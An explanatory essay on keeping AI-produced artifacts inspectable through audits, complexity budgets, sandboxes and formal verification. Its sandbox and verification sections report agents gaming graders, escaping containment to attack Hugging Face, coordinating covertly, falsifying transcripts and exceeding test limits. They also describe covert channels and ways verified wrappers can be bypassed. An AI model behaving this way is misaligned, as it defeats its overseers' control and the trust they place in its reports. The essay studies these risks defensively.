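At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding a failure. Like spot checks of code, random audits can reveal a widespread problem but will probably miss a single dangerous project. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that looks risky, such as that of a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have declined. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, a 25% failure rate requires 35 audits instead of 17.

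Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is little for a company of that size. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Auditors would need this kind of access, but the commitment doesn't include testing what staff understand. A company under competitive pressure could also weaken a voluntary scheme.

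The audits deal well with the volume limit, because a company that produces more than its staff can understand should start to fail them. At the depth limit, the audits can only stop the work. The engineers who couldn't explain their kernel would probably fail an audit of it, and the company would then have to study the kernel, replace it with something simpler or do without it.

The audits require only the industry's usual understanding of a trained model's internals, so a company can pass every audit without knowing why its model behaves as it does. The audits therefore leave out the trained model, the artifact that people understand least. The standard would also drop if the industry came to understand its models less well.

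### Limiting how complex an artifact can become

Sheth and colleagues don't specify a unit for their complexity budgets, which cap how much an artifact can change from one version to the next. The unit could be the number of lines changed for a program, or the number of parts for a circuit.

A budget of this kind helps reviewers keep up with volume. Sheth and colleagues write that the registry of add-on skills for OpenClaw, the agent that rewrote its own instructions, reportedly grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of the agent's launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. A limit on new entries would have given reviewers more time, but users would have had fewer skills to choose from.

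Sheth and colleagues don't measure how much a budget would reduce performance, but the evolved programs for placing models on graphics processors give some idea. A limit of 100 lines would have allowed the 66-line program but not the 456-line one, which scored higher on the benchmark. A limit on each step could also keep a search from reaching a better design that requires several changes at once. Sheth and colleagues would accept looser controls in art or games than in science or robotics, where mistakes can do more harm.

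Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the size of the whole system, since one that gains 20 lines every working day grows by about 5,000 lines a year. A limit on total size would stop that growth, but it would keep the system understandable only if size is a good guide to difficulty. Thompson's tone detector used only 32 cells, yet two specialists couldn't explain how it measured time.

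## Sandboxes and their limits

A sandbox restricts what artifacts can reach, however strange they become, whereas a complexity budget is meant to keep them simple enough to inspect. If a program has no route to the network, nobody needs to work out whether it would misuse the network. Operators still have to understand the sandbox, but people designed it, and the same sandbox can hold a 45-line program or a 456-line one. Web browsers rely on sandboxes to run programs from websites that their users know nothing about.

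A sandbox therefore seems to answer the second step of the argument against inspection, that judging an artifact requires understanding it. Whether it does depends on how well the sandbox isolates the artifact and on what eventually has to pass in or out.

### What the walls depend on

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of running someone else's program on private data while being sure that it won't pass the data on. Complete isolation would achieve this, since the program could call no other program and keep nothing when it finished. But most useful programs need services from other programs, each of which must then be either trustworthy or confined as well. Lampson also pointed out that a program can leak data through channels not meant for communication, for example by varying the speed of a shared computer in a pattern that someone outside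 can read.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks. Researchers would have to test such a system before knowing its abilities or goals, and "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe" might themselves be dangerous. Besides blocking network access, they would need to keep accurate logs, prevent tests running side by side from communicating, and be able to return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They should also set tripwires that stop the test if the system explores places it was meant to stay out of.

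Operators can choose among several kinds of wall:

| Type of sandbox | How it works | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The operating system lets a program use only certain files and functions | The operating system and the list of permissions |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files and network but shares the host's operating system | The core of that operating system and the container's settings |
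| Virtual machine | A second operating system runs inside the first | The virtualisation software and the processor |
| Physical separation | The computer has no outside connection | The hardware, and the people who work with it |

The last column lists part of the "trusted base", which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not prove. Babcock and colleagues cite security holes in both process restrictions and leading virtual machine products. Physical separation has weaknesses too, because developers may connect the machine to something just to get around a technical problem. The researchers therefore recommend several layers, so that a system has to break one before it can attack the next.

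The trusted base can be far too big to inspect. The Linux kernel, which many containers share, has tens of millions of lines of code. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to read 30 million of them. People trust the kernel anyway, because thousands of programmers have worked on it and attackers have spent decades looking for holes. That is a good reason, but it depends on how hard people have found the kernel to break, and AI systems may find it easier. Engineers can also prove some of the software in a trusted base correct, though the proofs have a trusted base of their own.

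### A self-improving agent in a box

One person can now build a fairly thorough sandbox for a self-improving agent. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that looks for better solutions to open problems and can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. Everything the agents may change is in one part of the system, and everything that would let them change their own grades is in a fixed core that they cannot write to. The safeguards work like this:

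1. Each agent starts in a fresh container, with the network off and the system files read-only, and works there for up to about an hour.
2. The core keeps its own record of the tools the agent uses, and doesn't rely on the agent's account.
3. The core scores the solution in a separate sandbox. If the task has hidden test data, no agent ever sees the data or the score on it.
4. Once an agent has spent its allowance, normally $4, the core stops it at its next call to the language model.
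5. If the system proposes a change to itself, the core rejects any change that alters one of the core's own files by even a byte. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks. The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the old version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

The core also decides which version gets copied, so the system stays in what Müller and his co-authors call a breeder setting. Only the review of large gains requires anyone to understand what an agent has written. That review makes sense because a sudden leap is often a sign of cheating, but a trick that gained 0.2 would go through without review. The threshold hasn't really been tested yet, since the only change the system wrote for itself gained 0.017 on one set of tasks, and the core rejected it for doubling the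 cost.

Human understanding goes mostly into the grading. Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the programs that check the answers, and rechecked every result. Agents still exploited loose scoring rules four times, though they never broke out of the sandbox. One task was to build a neural network that can add ten-digit numbers using as few adjustable parameters as possible. An agent seemed to get down to one parameter in two and a half minutes, but it had only rewritten four of its five parameters as fixed constants, which the scorer didn't count.

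In two of the four cases, the agents mentioned the trick in their notes or messages before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading these is an easy precaution, but it works only as long as the agents keep writing them honestly. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape or to read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for them.

### Replacing the reviewer

The system also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the checking program itself. Normally such a program has no effect until a person approves it, but in this mode three automatic checks replace that approval. The core runs the program on cases with known answers. A second agent tries to make the program accept invalid solutions, and the core repeats each attempt. At the end, another agent checks the best solution without seeing the original checking program.

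These checks stopped a false discovery in the first of three runs. The first agent had taken 215 as the record for a problem, but the second agent noticed that a public leaderboard already listed 223.

In the second run, all the checks missed a simple mistake. The problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparators as possible. A comparator takes two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The record was 180, and the agent wanted a network of 186 comparators to score 0 and one of 175 to score 1. It wrote the range the wrong way round. For a network of n comparators, the two formulas are:

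intended score = (186 − n) / 11

actual score = (n − 175) / 11

The record of 180 therefore scored 0.455 instead of 0.545, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. The system would have treated the discovery as a worse result and left it out of its report. No agent found a valid network of 179, so the mistake made no difference. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on an earlier task, but caught it before any agent started work.

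The checks tested whether the program accepted the right solutions, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. Ganesan plans to add a test for this, which should be easy. But noticing that the test was missing required someone to understand what the score was for.

Zhang and colleagues use similar safeguards for their agents, including containers, a restricted network, and limits on time and memory. In their main experiments, they also prevent the agents from changing the evaluation or the way agents are chosen for copying. They accept that this limits how far the agents can modify themselves. They warn that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems become more capable.

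### A barrier that failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but let them use a shared internal service to install software. Containment therefore depended partly on that service, much as Lampson would have expected. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

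OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down the shared service. The security team removed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or realise how much it mattered. On July 19, a security alert flagged unusual activity, and the next day OpenAI connected it to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

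Because of the sandbox, OpenAI's staff did not have to understand every agent, but they still had to recognise a breach. The investigation then ran into the volume limit, because METR's team had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The team left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The July tests thus failed to meet at least three of the requirements that Babcock and colleagues had set ten years earlier: no unintended channels, no contact between tests, and logs that people can trust.

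OpenAI has since locked away the model mainly responsible, tightened its sandboxes and limits on internet access, and devoted more computing power to monitoring agents' reasoning. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

### Training can push against the walls

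Most of the agents that broke out were stuck on their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the required answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this could not raise their scores.

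This matters for evolved systems because selection can favour whatever escapes the sandbox. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that helped produce the model, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

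Developers can repair such environments, but this again takes human judgement. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and removed those environments until it had fixed them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms.

### Doors that people left open

Several other incidents in 2026 looked like escapes but were not. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, so the models could reach those systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

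Nobody noticed these cases at the time. Anthropic found the first three by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

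Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, and to have the model look for ways out first, under close human supervision. A monitor also blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access during its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, according to Mobile Europe. It later found such behaviour in ten of 122 runs, across several models. The institute no longer allows internet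 access as standard in its tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on other sites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It can't suspend access everywhere, because a model that looks things up or fills in forms for people needs the web. Once operators grant that access, the sandbox can't block only the improper uses.

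A stronger virtual machine would have prevented none of these cases. They show that people make mistakes when they set up sandboxes and decide what to let through, and that these mistakes can go unnoticed for months. The OpenAI incident is much better evidence that models can defeat controls designed to stop them.

More recent models are even better at this kind of attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July break-in, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through its small, weakly defended network.

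Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it, that the models' safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models were also attacking a target inside a simulation, not escaping from it. A company network offers many more ways in than a container with no connections. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A sandbox that has survived years of attack by people may not last as long against thousands of attempts at that price.

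### The problem at the exit

If a sandbox never fails, a program that stays inside it and sends nothing out is safe but useless. For the program to be useful, an artifact has to leave the sandbox, and somebody must decide whether to let it out. The sandbox does not make this decision easier. The coding agent that deleted its evaluators' log markers ran in an isolated environment, and its change was just as misleading to a reviewer as it would have been anywhere else.

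Operators can first watch how the artifact behaves inside the sandbox. This will catch many faults, but conditions outside may differ, as they did when someone opened a window near Thompson's circuit. Babcock and colleagues add that a system that detects it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for.

A better reply is to leave the program in the sandbox and let out only its answers, in a form that a simple program can check. This would work well for the evolved programs that place models on graphics processors, because their output is just a list of which model goes where. A short program could confirm that every model fits and calculate the highest pressure on any processor. If the evolved program crashed, took too long or gave a worse answer than the human-written rule, the cluster could use the rule's placement instead. Operators would get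 most of the benefit without anyone reading the 456 lines.

The Infinity Machine's sorting problem shows how strong such a check can be. A network of comparators that correctly sorts every possible input of zeros and ones will sort any numbers. A network that sorts 31 numbers has 2³¹ such inputs, or about 2.1 billion, and the checking program tries them all in about 15 seconds. One agent found a network of 179 comparators that failed on only one input. A test on a million random inputs would have had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of exposing the failure. The full check rejected the network without anyone having to understand it.

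Ganesan's system improved on the best published results for four problems in quantum information, all of which had answers that a program could check. It did less well at searching measurements of starlight for new planets, where no exact check exists. Ganesan rewrote the checking program four times, twice because agents had exploited it. The final version rejected all 80 fake planets in a trial, but missed 13 of 60 known candidates in one set and 19 of 49 known planets in another. The search produced one possible planet, which could still turn out to be a pair of stars.

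Babcock and colleagues discuss a much tighter restriction, letting a system answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 possible messages, few enough for operators to consider what each might lead to. A 20-character text written with 90 different symbols has more than 10³⁹ possible versions. The restriction would also make it harder for the system to persuade people to release it. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded people to release him, even though those people had money at stake.

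But a short answer can still be false. If operators ask whether a new drug is safe, a single false "yes" could kill people. To be safe, answers have to be checkable as well as short, and few important questions have such answers. Babcock and colleagues say that the multiple-choice restriction would severely reduce a system's usefulness and make it harder to study. A developer with competitors would be unlikely to accept it.

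Much of what AI companies now want from their systems doesn't fit through a narrow exit. Code that trains a new model, for example, is valuable because it runs with real data on real hardware, and it produces another system that nobody fully understands. A placement has one clear purpose, so people can specify what makes it acceptable in a few lines of code, but nobody has a comparable list of criteria for a trained model.

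## Formal verification and its limits

Some programs are useful only outside a sandbox, where nobody can check each result before it takes effect. Operators can instead require a mathematical proof that such a program meets its specification, and have a computer check the proof before the program runs. People then need to understand the specification and the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes, but not the program or the proof itself.

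### A proof that a small program can check

Suppose an AI agent can make payments, and its operator wants no payment to exceed $100. A program called "cap" stands between the agent and the bank. It receives the amount x that the agent asks for and passes on an amount of its own. Verifying it takes four ingredients:

1. Specification: for every whole number x, cap(x) ≤ 100.
2. Program: if x > 100, return 100. Otherwise, return x.
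3. Proof: every x is either above 100 or not. If it is, the program returns 100, and 100 ≤ 100. If it isn't, the program returns x, which is at most 100.
4. Checker: a small program that confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and that the last line is the specification.

If the proof had covered only x > 100 and x < 100, the checker would have rejected it, because those cases leave out x = 100.

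An evolved program might instead return (x + 100 − |x − 100|) / 2, where the bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Few readers would see at a glance what this does. When x is above 100, the difference is x − 100 and the formula gives 100. Otherwise the difference is 100 − x and the formula gives x. The checker would accept this proof too, so the operator could read the same one-line specification and install the program without following the algebra.

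Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models, because a checker will reject any invalid proof they hallucinate. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program is safe, but a checker doesn't need one, because it can reject a safe program whose proof nobody has found.

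In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed "proof-carrying code", in which a program's supplier sends a proof with it and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. An evolutionary search could follow the same rule, requiring a proof for every new program before it leaves the sandbox. *Keel* (2026) applies the idea to BPF programs, which run inside the core of the Linux operating system, and its checker comes with a proof of its own correctness. Its developers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to an earlier checker. Keel never crashed, while the test exposed at least five bugs in the earlier checker.

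### What Lean settled about VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. Both companies also supplied versions written for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code (Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Reading the code at 400 lines an hour would take more than 180 hours. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic posted it, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers such Lean proofs more certain than journals normally require (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

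The theorem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up a product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this makes a big difference. An algebraic circuit, which uses only additions and multiplications and can reuse intermediate results, can compute the determinant of an n × n table in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof shows that for the permanent, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

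2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n). The bound outgrows every polynomial because (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed k. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3, which is also enough.

Lean verified that the theorem follows from its axioms, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it does. Lean could not check whether the code states the theorem mathematicians care about, so somebody has to read the definitions of a circuit, its size and the permanent. If the definition of a circuit had left out the reuse of intermediate results, Lean would still have accepted a proof, but of a weaker theorem.

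A proof checker such as Lean tends to expose a statement that claims too much, but not one that claims too little. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem stating that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and Lean should accept no proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example, a version of Fermat's last theorem that does not exclude zero and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

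Comparator, a tool for Lean, divides the work of checking a proof between a person and a machine. One file states the theorem and leaves its proof blank, and an untrusted author supplies a solution in another. Comparator checks that the solution proves that exact theorem and uses only permitted axioms. A person then needs to read only the file with the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

Those definitions can be long. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

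The companies' proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false, another famous result from the autumn, had smaller discrepancies. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its paper that AI models "compared the Lean proof with the printed one". Neither detail threatens the main result. But if people leave that comparison to AI too, it may be that no person has read the one part that the checker can't judge.

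Proof checking has already worked on arguments near the limit of what people can follow. In October OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

The established example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. It has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4's developers spent about two person-years building it and 20 verifying it. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written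 machine-level code were correct. Few companies would pay for ten times as much proving as programming, so formal verification remained rare.

AI has now reduced the work that formal verification requires. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The programs were mostly short, and the researchers supplied the specifications. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Anthropic's coding agent that could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it.

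By 2026 AI agents were proving things about whole operating systems and libraries:

| Software | Size of the program | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by human experts | 8,700 lines | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6, by two experts with AI agents | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries, mostly by AI | typically 18,000 machine instructions each | about 600,000 each | a few weeks |

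The two experts are Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT, who verified xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching (Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages, however its eight processor cores interleave their work. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work. They never inspected the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they designed the approach in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

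The xv6 theorem also covers a sandbox in which a user can run an unverified program. The program can print anything but cannot corrupt the kernel. This answers part of the worry about sandboxes that are too big to inspect, because people can rely on a proof instead of decades of failed attacks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one process can't leak data to another, so Lampson's worry about hidden channels remains. They also haven't proved that the system will ever respond. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy their theorem, so they also ran xv6 to confirm that it works.

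Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with the company Theorem that covers far more software but proves less about it. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz test, which bombards part of the library with random data to see if it crashes. The project, called OSS-Verify, works like this:

1. Compile the library and its fuzz test into a single program, with added checks that make invalid memory use cause a crash.
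2. Generate a specification automatically, which states that the program ends normally for every input under 64 megabytes.
3. Have Claude write a proof, and have a proof checker called Rocq check it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, let it repair the library, generate a new specification and try again.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. It produced 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). One person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 200 years to read the proofs, but their volume doesn't matter here because Rocq checks them. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The 239 proofs are therefore a count of successes, not a success rate.

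The repairs still need checking. Claude could have made a proof easy by rewriting a library to do almost nothing, so the project penalised changes, and logged and audited every one.

A proof of this kind would have ruled out the crash in the evolved load-balancing program, which tried to read a ninth entry from a list of eight. It would not have stopped an evolved program from copying data to another computer, because a program can do that without crashing.

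### Proofs about a neural network itself

A trained neural network is a program, so engineers can try to prove things about it. A common method pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always zero. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron has no record that the two values are equal, so it calculates that their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the specification requires an output of at most 0.1, the verifier can't prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

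The verifier can split the range in two and try again. The difference is then at most 0.1 both for x between 0.4 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 0.6, so the proof succeeds. But halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces about 10³⁰ combinations. Practical tools track how neurons depend on one another and split only where necessary.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method called Reluplex to check properties of networks of 300 neurons that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models have. These tools have mostly been used to prove that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change the label.

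Besides size, another obstacle is that formal verification needs a precise definition of harm. Aviation experts can specify which positions and speeds are dangerous, but nobody has a formula for a harmful essay. For language models, researchers therefore tend to settle for bounds on how often something goes wrong. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes BEAVER, which bounds the probability that a model's output meets a precise requirement, such as a correct format or the absence of leaked personal data. Such a bound holds only for the inputs or prompts it was calculated for, and it would have to be recalculated every time the model changed.

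### Verifying the software around the AI

An AI agent acts through ordinary software that reads its output and then opens a file, calls a tool or sends a message. Moon and Varshney verify this software rather than the AI. They treat the AI as a black box that may choose any action the software accepts, including the worst one, and prove that the software still produces only permitted effects.

This approach was tried on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, whose interface has four kinds of action. Under its policy, the agent may read files only within its workspace folder, may use only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps.

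Suppose the workspace is the folder /work/ and the agent asks to read /private/keys.txt:

1. The request reaches the software as an action, "read", with the path attached. The proof assumes nothing about why the agent chose it.
2. The software compares the path with the workspace and finds that it doesn't start with /work/.
3. It produces an event that has no effect, opens nothing, and leaves its record of files read unchanged.
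4. The policy holds, because it restricts which files the software reads, and the software has read none.

If the agent asks for /work/notes.txt, the software opens the file and adds it to the record. As in the payment example, the verifier splits paths into those that start with /work/ and those that don't, and shows that the policy holds in both cases, rather than testing each path.

The theorem extends this to every sequence of actions. Write s for the state of the software before a step, a for the AI's action, e for the resulting event and s′ for the next state. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), which is true if the step is allowed. Moon and Varshney assume two things, and a verification tool for the Dafny language proves both for PocketFlow:

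- In a simplified model of the software, every possible sequence of actions leads only to allowed steps.
- The more detailed software model starts in a state that matches the simplified one. Each of its steps matches a step there with the same action and a corresponding event, and if the simplified step is allowed, so is the detailed one.

It follows that

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every step i, whatever actions the AI chooses

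The proof goes step by step, starting from a state in which the two models match. Whatever the AI does next in the detailed model, the simplified model has a matching step. Every step in the simplified model is allowed, so the detailed step is allowed too. The two models then match again, so the same argument applies to the AI's next action.

This approach suits evolved systems unusually well because the proof doesn't refer to the AI. The AI can be retrained, or evolved into something nobody understands, and the theorem still holds as long as the surrounding software stays the same. The safety certificates in the earlier examples, by contrast, expired as the system produced new artifacts. The system must not be able to rewrite the surrounding software, and Ganesan's research agent keeps its grading in a fixed core for the same reason.

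The theorem holds in the real world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the verified software, a further assumption that Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". An agent that finds a bug in the programming language, the operating system or the hardware can bypass that software, so they recommend placing a sandbox underneath it.

They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. The theorem does hold however capable the AI is, but the assumption becomes weaker. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the verified software, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they got past a shared service meant to contain them.

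The proof's value also depends on how much the interface permits. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing about what the agent will do. PocketFlow's four kinds of action fall far short of what a commercial coding agent needs, and Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for dozens.

Even a narrow interface can carry harmful content. An agent that is allowed to message its user can send a false message, and the policy can restrict the message's recipient and length but not its honesty. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from their method. A specification of honesty would have to identify misleading messages, which is difficult because a true sentence can mislead one reader and inform another.

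### Specifications that are wrong or empty

The payment program at the start of this section has a flaw that its proof cannot reveal. If the agent asks to pay −$500, the program passes the request on, because −500 is less than 100. Some banking software might treat this as a withdrawal from somebody else's account. The program meets its specification, but whoever wrote the specification overlooked negative numbers.

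PocketFlow's theorem guarantees that every file path in the record of files read starts with the name of the workspace. But many operating systems interpret two dots as "go up one folder", so /work/../private/keys.txt starts with /work/ and leads outside it. Unless another part of the software resolves such paths first, an agent could read the keys without violating the theorem. A programmer who knows this trick would spot the gap quickly, but only if they looked for it.

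Lim and colleagues found a similar weakness in OSS-Verify. A fuzz test usually calls the library in one fixed way, so a proof about the test covers only that way. In their example, a library reads data from a stream, and the test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. Claude's method can prove that this never crashes. Another program might read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. The library should stop the second read after the remaining 24 bytes, but it compares the request with the stream's total length and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end, where an attacker might find a password.

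To close this gap, Lim and colleagues write tests that can make any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library properly. AI agents extract the rules for legal use from the code and its documentation, and the researchers then check the tests by hand. They have done this for 29 libraries. This brings back human inspection, but of the rules for using a library instead of the library itself. The new tests are also harder to prove, because a proof must cover sequences of any length.

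AI-written specifications can also fail by restricting nothing. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write much of the specification for an agent that looks up documents from an approved list. Their template had a rule for tools but none for documents. When the models could see the agent's code, they correctly recorded that it used no tools. The rule "every tool used is on the approved list" was therefore trivially true, and Dafny accepted the proof even though nothing restricted which documents the agent read.

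Moon and Varshney had anticipated problems of this kind, so every specification had to pass three tests before the final check: the code had to be valid Dafny, and the proof had to fail both with its central claims removed and with a deliberate mistake added. The empty rule passed all three. When the models could not see the code, they treated reading a document as using a tool, so the rule did restrict the documents. Hiding the code helped in this case, but Moon and Varshney conclude that they need another test to catch rules that apply to nothing.

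A person could also have noticed this by reading the specification, which would have been much easier than reading the agent and its proof. Formal verification saves human effort when the specification is short and stays the same while programs change. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people wrote one program that generates a specification for each translation from Rocq to Lean, and AI then produced the translations and their proofs 350 times faster than people could have by hand. Translation is an ideal case because every item has to meet the same requirement, which is to mean the same as the original. People would have to keep writing new specifications for a system that keeps taking on new kinds of tasks.

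### Faults in what the proof takes for granted

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers, and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, for example because the operating system or network didn't behave as the proof assumed. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

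A more recent case follows the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a common tool for compressing data. The verified code held up very well, but the search found two bugs. According to a summary on jmason.ie (2026), one let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

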